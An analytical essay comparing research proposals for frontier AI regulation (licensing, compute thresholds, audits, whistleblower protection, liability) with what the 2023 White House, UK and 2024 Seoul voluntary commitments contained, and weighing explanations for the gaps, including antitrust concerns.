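# AI governance proposals left out of the 2023 and 2024 voluntary commitments

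## The voluntary commitments and the research that came before them

Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments three times asked AI companies to say publicly how they would address the risks of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time. The White House obtained eight promises in July 2023. That autumn the British government asked companies to publish their safety policies, and in May 2024 Britain and South Korea secured more promises at a summit in Seoul. Participation was voluntary, and none of the three efforts carried a penalty of its own for a company that broke its word.

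Researchers proposed stronger measures in the same period: licences for frontier AI, legal duties triggered by the amount of computing power used to train a model, mandatory independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and liability for harm. None of the five became a promise in any of the three exercises, although their texts include weaker versions of some.

The gap is puzzling because some of the same organizations were involved in both the research and the commitments. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed requiring a government licence to release the most capable models, and possibly to develop them. Of its 24 authors, four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind and one Microsoft. OpenAI posted the paper among its publications on 6 July 2023. Fifteen days later, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the White House pledge, which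 does not include a licensing requirement.

The overlap does not show that the companies proposed licences and dropped them two weeks later. The authors noted that a person's inclusion did not mean that their organization endorsed the paper, or even that the person agreed with every claim in it. Some of the companies' staff discussed licences in the paper, and the companies then signed commitments that left licences out. How much that omission means depends partly on what kind of document they were signing.

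### Pledges, contracts and laws

A pledge is a public promise. A company that breaks one may damage its reputation, but the pledge itself gives nobody the power to fine the company or take it to court. Consumer-protection agencies can sometimes act against a company whose public statements mislead its customers, but that power comes from a law, and the pledge is only evidence. A contract is an agreement in which each side gives something, and either side can ask a court to enforce it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that a government body writes under powers that a statute gives it.

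The same safety practice can be introduced in any of these ways. On 20 July 2023, one day before the White House announcement, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, recommended several of them. It wanted the federal government to make good safety practice a condition of its contracts with AI and cloud companies. It also wanted Congress to create a body that could enforce minimum standards for frontier AI, and to consider whether existing liability law was adequate for systems whose inner logic is opaque.

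The five proposals at issue here are these:

- Licensing is a rule that an activity, such as training or releasing a model, may not begin or continue without a government permit.
- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP) above which legal duties apply.
- An independent audit is an outside check of a developer or a model against a stated standard, ending in a finding.
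- Whistleblower protection is a legal right to report dangers or violations without retaliation, such as dismissal.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.

Anderljung and colleagues tentatively suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They estimated that a training run of that size would have cost around $100 million or more in computing alone.

### What the researchers asked for

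Anderljung and colleagues wrote about foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They focused on models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and saw three difficulties in regulating them. Dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer predicting or noticing them, and users keep discovering new ones after release. Safeguards against misuse are unreliable because attackers keep finding ways around them. Models also spread quickly. Meta gave researchers controlled access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, on several websites. Rules that cover only particular uses of a model, such as in policing or a power grid, would miss many of these problems, so they wanted oversight to start during development and continue after release.

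Their scheme has three building blocks. The first is a set of safety standards, which AI developers, academics, civil society and consumer representatives would write together and which could later become law. The second is a reliable view for regulators of what developers are doing, which could come from disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is compliance, with options ranging from voluntary certification, through a supervisory authority that can impose fines, to licences.

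The authors called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They also acknowledged that government regulation could slow innovation, concentrate power in the few companies that hold a licence, and leave regulators captured by the industry they oversee. They did not fully agree on how to define frontier AI, and they made no definite recommendation on where the legal line should fall.

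The other paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), was later and blunter. It warned that companies were racing to build systems that match or exceed human abilities in most cognitive work, while nobody knew how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. A 2023 notice of the same title from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, dates the paper to 24 October 2023, three months after the White House pledge. Britain had already asked companies for their safety policies, which appeared three days after the paper. Like the July paper, it has 24 authors, but none listed an AI company as an affiliation. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto is an author of both papers, and in July she also listed OpenAI.

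Bengio and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also proposed government oversight that gets stricter as systems become more dangerous. For frontier systems in general, regulators should require registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and should monitor the use of supercomputers. For systems with hazardous capabilities, companies should have to show that their plans keep risk acceptably low, and should be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments must be ready to license or halt development. In the meantime, companies should promptly publish "if-then commitments", which name the safety measures a company will take if it finds a specified dangerous capability in its models.

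| Proposal | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | An option for releasing, and potentially developing, the highest-risk models | Governments must be prepared to license exceptionally capable future systems |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP, as one option among several | No figure; registration of frontier systems and monitoring of supercomputer use |
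| Independent audit | Third-party audits, which regulators could require | No audit by name; access for regulators and independent scrutiny of company commitments |
| Whistleblower protection | Included, as a source of information for regulators | Included, as something regulators should require |
| Liability | A passing remark in a footnote | Included, for foreseeable and preventable harms |

The five proposals were never a single programme that researchers put forward and companies rejected. The July paper barely mentions liability, and the October paper has no compute threshold in the strict sense. Both papers also reserved licences for systems more dangerous than those then on the market, so it is somewhat less surprising that the July 2023 pledge left out licensing.

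### The White House commitments

Seven companies made the first round of promises on 21 July 2023. A summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups eight promises under safety, security and trust.

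Under safety, the companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. They also agreed to work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. Under security, they agreed to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Under trust, they agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and to publish reports on what their major new models can and cannot do. They also agreed to give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

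The commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which was represented by GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, and by DALL-E 2 for images. On the day of signing, those commitments therefore applied to no publicly available model.

The White House presented the pledge as a temporary measure rather than a replacement for law. The companies intended it to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called it "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

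Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, the chipmaker Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action and said that an executive order was coming. It also said that the President and Vice President had met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and that the administration had consulted twenty other countries while developing the commitments. The White House did not mention earlier drafts or what any company refused to sign, so its announcement does not show who kept a given idea out. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

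### The UK safety-policy exercise

Britain took a different approach by asking leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, made the request in September, and the policies appeared on 27 October. The UK Government's press release from that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's web page collecting the policies also includes Inflection, making the seven companies the same as the first signatories in Washington.

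The UK Government published a companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on the same day. It describes nine areas of practice, and many leading companies had already signed up to six of them in July. The three new ones were monitoring for misuse, checks on training data, and what the government called responsible capability scaling, in which a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it needs at each level of risk. The company also prepares to pause development or release if those safeguards are missing.

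Nobody signed this paper. British officials called it a "potential menu", mandated no particular combination of practices, and left companies to judge which ones applied to them, so a developer could ignore half of it without breaking a promise. An omission here should be read differently from an omission in the White House text, because the officials did not need any company's signature and could list an idea that every developer disliked. However, they consulted companies, academics and civil society when preparing the list, and it covered practices for developers rather than laws for Parliament to pass.

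The Bletchley Declaration, a separate document, records governments' shared view of AI's opportunities and risks and contains no company pledges. The countries attending the summit agreed to it on 1 November, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

### The Seoul commitments

The third exercise returned to signed promises and brought in new companies. On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced sixteen signatories, all listed in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine of them, the original seven plus Cohere and IBM, had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates,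 and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK Government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organizations had joined by 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty.

The companies' central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's account of the severe risks it tests for and what it will do when they appear. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text held in a database of AI policy documents, commits each company to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explaining how it will keep its models below them, and assigning staff and resources to the job. If no safeguard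 can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. Each company defines its own thresholds as levels of risk, with input from its home government "as appropriate". They differ from a compute threshold, which is a quantity of computation fixed in law.

The signatories also reaffirmed all eight items on the White House list as current best practice, so companies that had never signed in Washington now endorsed them too. The AGORA copy defines frontier AI to include models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them, which is slightly broader than the American definition.

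Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had asked companies for if-then commitments to cover the time until regulations were complete, and the Seoul pledge comes close to this. Their paper was not necessarily the source, since several companies were already working along these lines in October 2023. The pledge reflected what the researchers had asked of companies, but not the licences, liability rules and whistleblower protections they had asked of governments. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK Government's announcement, and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

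## What the texts leave out and what they keep in weaker form

A word search gives a rough idea of what is missing. The words "audit", "licence", "liability", "whistleblower" and "compute" do not appear in the White House text of July 2023 or in the AGORA copy of the Seoul commitments. The UK Government paper of October 2023 is much longer and has a good deal on audits and a little on compute. It mentions licences once, when discussing the terms on which developers share open-source models, and never mentions whistleblowers or liability.

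In the table below, "present" would mean that a text contains the whole proposal, and "weaker version" means that a clause serves part of the proposal's purpose, even if it doesn't name the proposal. Each cell gives the wording or the gap that the label is based on.

| Proposal | White House, July 2023 | UK paper, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Absent. Companies test major new models and decide on release themselves | Weaker version. Companies inform government before training and before deployment, and prepare to pause | Weaker version. Companies promise to stop if they cannot keep risk below their own thresholds |
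| Compute threshold | Weaker version. Some promises cover only models more powerful than GPT-4 and its peers; no figure | Weaker version. Companies tell government the most compute they plan to use; no figure triggers this | Weaker version. Promises cover models that match or exceed the most advanced; no figure |
| Mandatory independent audit | Weaker version. External red-teaming, under a regime the company designs | Weaker version. "Independent audits" are one example of external verification | Weaker version. Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
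| Whistleblower protection | Absent. Insiders appear only as a threat to model weights | Weaker version, for outsiders only. Legal safe harbour for security researchers who report flaws | Absent. Insiders again appear only as a threat |
| Liability | Absent. Companies "have a duty" to make products safe, but nobody harmed gains a claim | Absent. No clause on compensation | Absent. "Accountable" refers to internal roles and resources |

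No cell reads "present". The UK paper comes closest on audits, because it names them, but companies were free to ignore the suggestion.

### Permission to train and release

Anderljung and colleagues discussed a licensing scheme in which a developer would keep its release licence only by meeting specified safety standards. They compared this to the rules for medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins. The regulator might also have powers to demand information, inspect sites and revoke licences.

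In the White House pledge, the companies promised to red-team all major public releases of new models within its scope, but not to hold back a model that did badly. They also agreed to publish the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", though the pledge does not define what result would make a model unfit.

The accompanying announcement also let developers decide whether to release model weights, as long as they considered the security risks. A company could consider those risks, release the weights anyway and still meet the commitment. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, the think tank's executive vice president, called the line on model weights "a gaping hole". Meta had released its Llama 2 model the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online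 within a day.

The UK Government paper suggested more contact between companies and government. Before training a model, a company would explain to the relevant authorities why the planned run did not pose an unacceptable risk. It would update them when the model reached one of the company's risk thresholds, and again before deployment, once it had put safeguards in place and reassessed the remaining risk. The company would still make the decision itself, whereas a licensing authority might want much the same information but would then approve or refuse the request.

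The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise of the three, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risk below the company's thresholds. A company that held back a model under this promise would be in the same position as one refused a licence. But the company sets the thresholds, assesses whether a model has crossed them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. According to the AGORA copy, it "should be possible to assess" whether a breach has occurred, but nobody outside the company has the job of doing so. The signatories also kept the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they explain the changes publicly, so a company close to a threshold could move it.

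### Which models the promises cover

The case for a compute threshold is largely practical. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training, so the developer and a regulator can both tell in advance whether the rules apply. Capability is harder to use as a trigger because it can't be tested until the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute only as an initial way to identify models of concern, since better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model.

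The White House text instead compares models with GPT-4 and its peers, but does not define "overall more powerful" or appoint anyone to measure it. Tim Fist, a fellow at CNAS, pointed out that under this wording the promises did not cover future systems that only equalled GPT-4, and apparently did not cover narrower systems either.

The baseline changed when eight more companies joined in September 2023. Under the second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), each company compares a new model with its own most advanced one. This brought in companies some way behind the frontier, whose next model might be weaker than GPT-4 but better than anything they had made before. It also meant two companies could release equally capable models and have different obligations. Most of the other wording stayed the same, but a few qualifications were added. For example, companies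 had to give attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

The UK paper comes closer to registration, in which a developer notifies a government of a large training run in advance. Officials suggested that companies share the following before training:

- the maximum compute they plan to use, where it is located and who provides it;
- a general description of the model and its training data;
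- evidence from smaller models that the full run will not be too dangerous;
- their risk assessments, and the dangerous capabilities they predict;
- their plans for testing the model during and after training.

Companies would then send updates during training, including test results and any unexpected capabilities. The UK Government did not say how large a training run had to be before a company should report it. Some countries did not yet have an obvious institution to receive the reports, and the officials acknowledged that governments were still working out which institutions should.

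At Seoul, companies agreed to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", and to share details unsuitable for publication with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". This left open what they should share and with whom. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) addresses this gap. The information it lists includes the security measures a company has taken, the internal and external groups that will test the model, and how many weeks or months they will have.

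The risk thresholds in the Seoul text do not fill this gap. Signatories could base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use a model, or "other relevant risk factors". A company could perhaps count compute among those other factors, but the text does not require this.

### Outside checks

All three texts include some form of outside testing, so the differences in wording matter most for audits. An auditor applies a standard, which a developer or model can fail to meet. Red-teaming may go deeper than an audit, but it does not by itself include a standard for passing.

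The White House signatories agreed to draw on independent experts and to test for dangers including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves. Each company would design its own testing regime, and the text does not specify how much access or time the experts should have. In its introduction, the White House told companies that they had a duty to publish the results, but the numbered promises require them to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only where disclosure is responsible. Some caution makes sense, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous. But a company could also use the exception to withhold an embarrassing result, and no outsider has the right to check.

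Fist, at CNAS, welcomed the pledge but wanted a way for companies to prove they had kept it. He was thinking particularly of security, where a company can technically do what it promised without doing it well enough to reduce the risk.

Anderljung and colleagues had argued that good external scrutiny would need auditors and red-teamers with experience of advanced models, enough access to test them realistically, and enough time and money. They warned that without adequate resources, a shallow audit could give false assurance. They also said the results should be published or go to a regulator.

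The UK Government paper is detailed and demanding on most of these points. According to the paper, evaluators should be independent, have enough time, and be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) and test versions without the usual safeguards. They should also be free to discuss their results, with restrictions for proprietary or dangerous information. Officials separately listed "independent audits" as one way to verify that a company was following its own policy on scaling up capabilities. They described the third-party audit market as "nascent" and expected it to grow as more organizations used it.

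An audit of this kind would measure a company against rules it wrote itself. In the regulatory version, a public authority could order an audit against established safety frameworks and penalize a developer for failing to comply. In the British version, a company could decline the audit, and the paper sets no penalty for a bad result.

The researchers had hardened their position by the time of the Seoul summit. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a revision of their October paper, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on regulators to require access for external auditors from the start of a model's development. Auditors would work on site, examine the model's internals and be able to fine-tune it. *Science* published the paper on 20 May 2024, one day before the companies announced their commitments.

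The Seoul wording is much looser. Risk assessments "should consider" results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or home governments. Companies also promise to explain "how, if at all" they involve governments, academics, civil society and the public in assessing risks and checking compliance, which a company could do by stating that it involves none of them.

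In a separate policy paper, the UK government recorded that governments recognized "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their countries. This suggests some public responsibility for outside testing, but it does not require companies to give evaluators access.

### People who report dangers and people who suffer harm

The whistleblower rules that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind would protect people who take safety-critical information to the government. The White House signatories instead addressed the danger that insiders might pose, agreeing to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff who need it and to run an insider threat detection programme. These measures are reasonable, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. But the companies made no promise about how they would treat an employee who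 reported a danger. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed the commitment on insider threats and made no such promise either.

The UK Government paper goes into more detail about staff. Under the heading of insider risk, it recommends screening everyone with access to a company's assets, monitoring for security problems and for personal issues that might affect work, and setting up clear reporting procedures. Nothing in it would protect an employee who used those procedures to complain about the company itself.

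The nearest thing to whistleblower protection is a passage on product security, which recommends that security researchers have a way to report vulnerabilities and receive "legal safe harbour", meaning protection from legal action over the report. This could matter a great deal to an outside researcher who fears a lawsuit, but it would do much less for an engineer who believes that managers have ignored a failed safety test. The engineer probably fears dismissal most, and the problem is a management decision rather than a software flaw. The engineer may also want to tell a regulator, whereas the safe harbour concerns reports to the company. The bug bounties in the White House text, which reward people for finding weaknesses in AI systems, have similar limits.

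The texts leave out liability entirely. The first part of the White House document refers three times to companies' duties to the public, but none of the eight promises entitles an injured person to compensation. One of the three headings in the Seoul text calls companies "accountable" for developing and deploying models safely, but the promise under it is to maintain internal governance frameworks and assign roles, responsibilities and resources.

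Bengio and colleagues proposed that developers defend their plans in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and that governments hold them liable if its claims later proved false. The Seoul commitments did not require a company to pay anyone if the account in its safety framework turned out to be wrong. An injured person might still have been able to sue under ordinary law, but the commitments did not improve that person's position.

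### What experts supported in May 2023

Some of these practices had strong support among specialists before the White House announcement. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society to take a survey, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The questions were about "AGI labs", meaning companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks) or doing similar research.

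Experts rated 50 practices on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average score was 1.39 and every practice scored above zero, so the differences between scores are more informative than the overall agreement.

| Practice in the survey | Mean score | Treatment in the White House text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 1.80 | Weaker version: external red-teaming |
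| External red teams before deployment | 1.76 | Included |
| Reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs | 1.72 | Weaker version: working towards sharing information about risks |
| Bug bounty programmes | 1.50 | Included |
| Third-party audits of company governance | 1.34 | Absent |
| Registering large training runs with a government | 1.06 | Absent |
| Notifying a government before deployment | 0.90 | Absent |

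Model audits scored higher than bug bounties, yet only bug bounties entered the pledge in full. Nearly all respondents agreed with both (98% for audits and 94% for bug bounties), but 84% agreed strongly with audits, compared with 55% for bug bounties. Expert support alone therefore did not decide what the companies signed. The survey described audits that companies could commission themselves before deploying a powerful model, so a voluntary pledge could have included them without any new law.

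The result is less informative about mandatory audits, because Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether governments should require audits, who should set the standard, or what should happen to a model that failed. They also suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement throughout the survey. External red-teaming, which the companies did promise, scored almost as high as audits, so a defender of the pledge could argue that the pledge included the substance of what experts wanted.

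The omissions match the survey scores more closely for practices that involve the government. Registering training runs and notifying a government before deployment were among the less popular ideas, and the pledge includes neither. Company staff also supported them less than academics did, with averages of 0.87 against 1.64 for registration and 0.55 against 1.45 for notification, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers speculated that respondents were unsure which government body should receive a registration, a detail the survey had deliberately left open.

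The survey has no scores for licensing, liability or whistleblower protection. One respondent suggested, as a missing practice, that labs should adequately protect whistleblowers. Liability came up in a workshop held alongside the survey as an obstacle to spreading good practice, because a company that identifies and discloses a risk may create evidence for a lawsuit against itself.

The sample has other weaknesses. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they probably favoured people they already knew. Those who replied may also have differed from those who did not. Two of the researchers, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote the July paper on frontier regulation, which cites the survey, so the two works are not independent evidence of what experts thought.

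About half of the respondents, 25 people, worked at AGI labs. They gave model audits an average score of 1.80, the same as the whole sample, which suggests that at least some people inside the companies supported outside checks. They answered for themselves, though, so their scores do not show what their employers were willing to sign.

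## Four explanations for the omissions

There are four main explanations for why the commitments left out the five proposals. The first is that a company cannot issue itself a government permit or give strangers a new right to sue, so officials left such measures to legislatures. The second is that every signatory could refuse to sign, so the commitments excluded expensive or intrusive terms. The third is that the standards, auditors and test methods the proposals needed did not yet exist. The fourth is that the proposals were poor policy and it was right to leave them out.

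More than one of these explanations can be true, and different ones may apply to different proposals. Merit, unlike the others, is a judgement about whether the omission was right. It explains an omission only if somebody with influence over the text believed at the time that leaving the proposal out was right.

### What is known about the negotiations

The chief of staff, Jeff Zients, and his deputy Bruce Reed, who was in charge of the administration's AI strategy, attended the White House meeting with AI chief executives on 4 May 2023 (White House, 2023). *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Reed from the week of the October 2023 executive order on AI, reports that officials told the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry, and that Reed's office then worked with them on a document setting out what the firms "might agree to". When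 critics called the result toothless, the profile says, officials answered that it was what was possible in a month.

By 9 June, Zients had said on a podcast that the companies were "stepping forward" with commitments, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). The administration had chosen voluntary commitments partly because it worried that the regulatory process would be too slow.

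The profile is the best direct evidence for the consent explanation, since it describes officials asking companies for ideas and then writing down terms the companies might accept. But "might agree to" is the journalist's phrase, and the profile does not name any proposal from officials that a company refused. Officials may have suggested licences and met resistance, or they may never have raised them. The deadline also matters, because a month is too short to design an audit regime even if every company wants one.

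In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the chairs of eight roundtables held at Bletchley on 1 November summarized the discussions without attributing views to anyone. Licensing was on the agenda of the roundtable about national policymakers, but the chair's summary does not mention it. The participants may have disagreed about it, or the chair may have thought other points mattered more. Stronger measures could be discussed, though, since the summary of the roundtable on loss of control mentions the possibility of greater restrictions on frontier development, or even a pause in some of it.

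These discussions took place five days after the UK Government published its paper on safety practices, so they cannot have shaped that paper. They are evidence of what people at the summit were thinking rather than of how officials drafted the list. The Seoul commitments list what the companies agreed to, but the text alone doesn't show whether any company objected to a stronger draft.

### The limits of a pledge

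A company cannot license itself, because a licence needs an authority that can refuse it. It could promise to follow an outside body's decisions, but it could later withdraw that promise, which would not bind rivals that never signed. Liability has a similar problem, since a company cannot change the law that decides when injured third parties can sue.

From the start, officials described the pledge as incomplete. The White House wrote in the text that managing AI's risks would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". On the day of the announcement, Zients told Axios (2023) that the government needed legislation to build its expertise, to gain "the regulatory authority to hold the private sector accountable" and to make the companies' actions last. Reed said in a separate interview that government would have to do a lot more and that he thought the companies recognized this.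 In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023), Paul Scharre called the pledge a valuable first step but said it had to lead to binding regulation.

British ministers heard the same view at Bletchley. Michelle Donelan chaired the roundtable on what developers should do, and its summary calls company policies "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation.

These statements show that officials expected laws to follow, but they are weaker evidence that officials left out a particular proposal because a law would deal with it. Neither Zients nor Reed mentioned licences or liability to Axios. The clause ending the promises once similar regulations came into force suggests that the White House expected future rules to cover at least the subjects already in the pledge, but it does not show whether officials had set the omitted proposals aside for Congress.

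The text also allowed individual companies to make additional commitments without waiting for their rivals. A company could have promised to hire an independent auditor before every major release, to run extra tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or not to punish employees who reported safety concerns to the government. It could even have offered its customers compensation by contract. The limits of a pledge therefore explain the absence of licensing well, but they do much less to explain the absence of audits, compute thresholds and whistleblower protections.

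### Antitrust law

A stricter joint pledge could have created an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies all promised not to train models above a certain size, their customers could argue that the companies had agreed to stop competing to build better ones.

Four subscribers to AI services made an argument of this kind in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Six days later, the subscribers sued the four companies on behalf of a proposed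 nationwide class. They argue that paid subscriptions are less valuable when the main rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on what executives said in public. Stan (2026) noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs use Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as evidence of intent. A company considering a joint safety promise now has reason to worry about even asking in public whether it is legal.

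These are allegations, and many antitrust specialists think existing law leaves room for genuine safety work. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower or coordinated rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Justice Department can give such guidance in a business review letter, which tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert thought a standard-setting organization could address safety concerns within current law.

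Another expert was more cautious and doubted that courts may weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many gave each answer, so the exercise is a rough guide to opinion. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, took a similar view to the majority, writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

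The current US government has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

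All of this came three years after the White House pledge, so it cannot show what the drafters feared. But some researchers had already worried by 2023 that antitrust law might limit cooperation on safety. Ee and O'Brien mentioned this concern in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and thought the White House's endorsement might ease it. The signatories promised to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum within five days, so antitrust law evidently did not stop them from working together on standards.

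The antitrust risk is greatest for promises that restrict what companies make or when they release it, such as a joint cap on training compute. A threshold that only triggers extra testing is much safer. Antitrust law seems unlikely to prevent a company from hiring an auditor or protecting whistleblowers, because neither reduces competition between products. At Seoul, the companies promised to hold back models that were too dangerous, but each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself. This carries less antitrust risk than a shared stopping point would, though that may not be why the commitment was designed this way.

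### Company consent

Because the White House wanted all seven companies to sign, the least willing one could in effect veto a clause. The loose wording on releasing model weights is a likely example. Meta let people download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were more cautious and some had warned of misuse. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the companies had not reached a consensus. They inferred this from the companies' known positions, but a clause that both Meta and its more cautious rivals could sign would probably have been worded much like this one.

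The government also had little leverage over companies. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, said in December 2024 that "we have very little control over what companies put out in the United States". In CSIS's transcript, *International AI Policy* (2024), he contrasts AI with nuclear technology, space and the early internet, which the Defense Department had funded and could therefore shape. Buchanan was discussing a later national security memorandum, not the 2023 pledge, but the same limit applied in 2023. Without a new law, officials could offer a company good publicity and warn it that regulation was coming, but they could not make it sign.

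Other groups had less influence. The White House held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, according to NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (Michigan Public, 2023). But the White House did not ask those leaders to sign anything, so they had no veto. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that company leaders should be part of the conversation but not lead it.

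Companies also had a reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* notes that the FTC has sometimes treated a broken public promise as an unfair or deceptive practice. A regulator could easily show that a company had missed a numerical threshold or skipped a promised audit, but would struggle to show that it had failed to give a risk "significant attention", the White House's wording for red-teaming.

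The need for company consent does not fully explain the omissions from the British paper, which required no signatures. If company vetoes were the only cause, the paper should contain much more than the pledges do. It goes further on audits and reporting to government, but not on liability or protection for a company's own staff, even though a policy against retaliation would have fitted easily into a list of good practices for developers. Companies may have influenced the list through consultation, but something else may also have kept these ideas out.

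### Readiness

A promise to pass an audit means little until someone has decided what a model must do to pass. In its text, the White House called model evaluation, including red-teaming, "an open area of scientific inquiry". *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), another Associated Press story, published by Fortune, reported that some of the commitments involved outside oversight but did not say who would carry out the audits. NPR's example of outside testing was a hacking convention in Las Vegas the following month, where people would test systems from companies including Google and OpenAI. This kind of testing was useful, but it was far from an established auditing profession.

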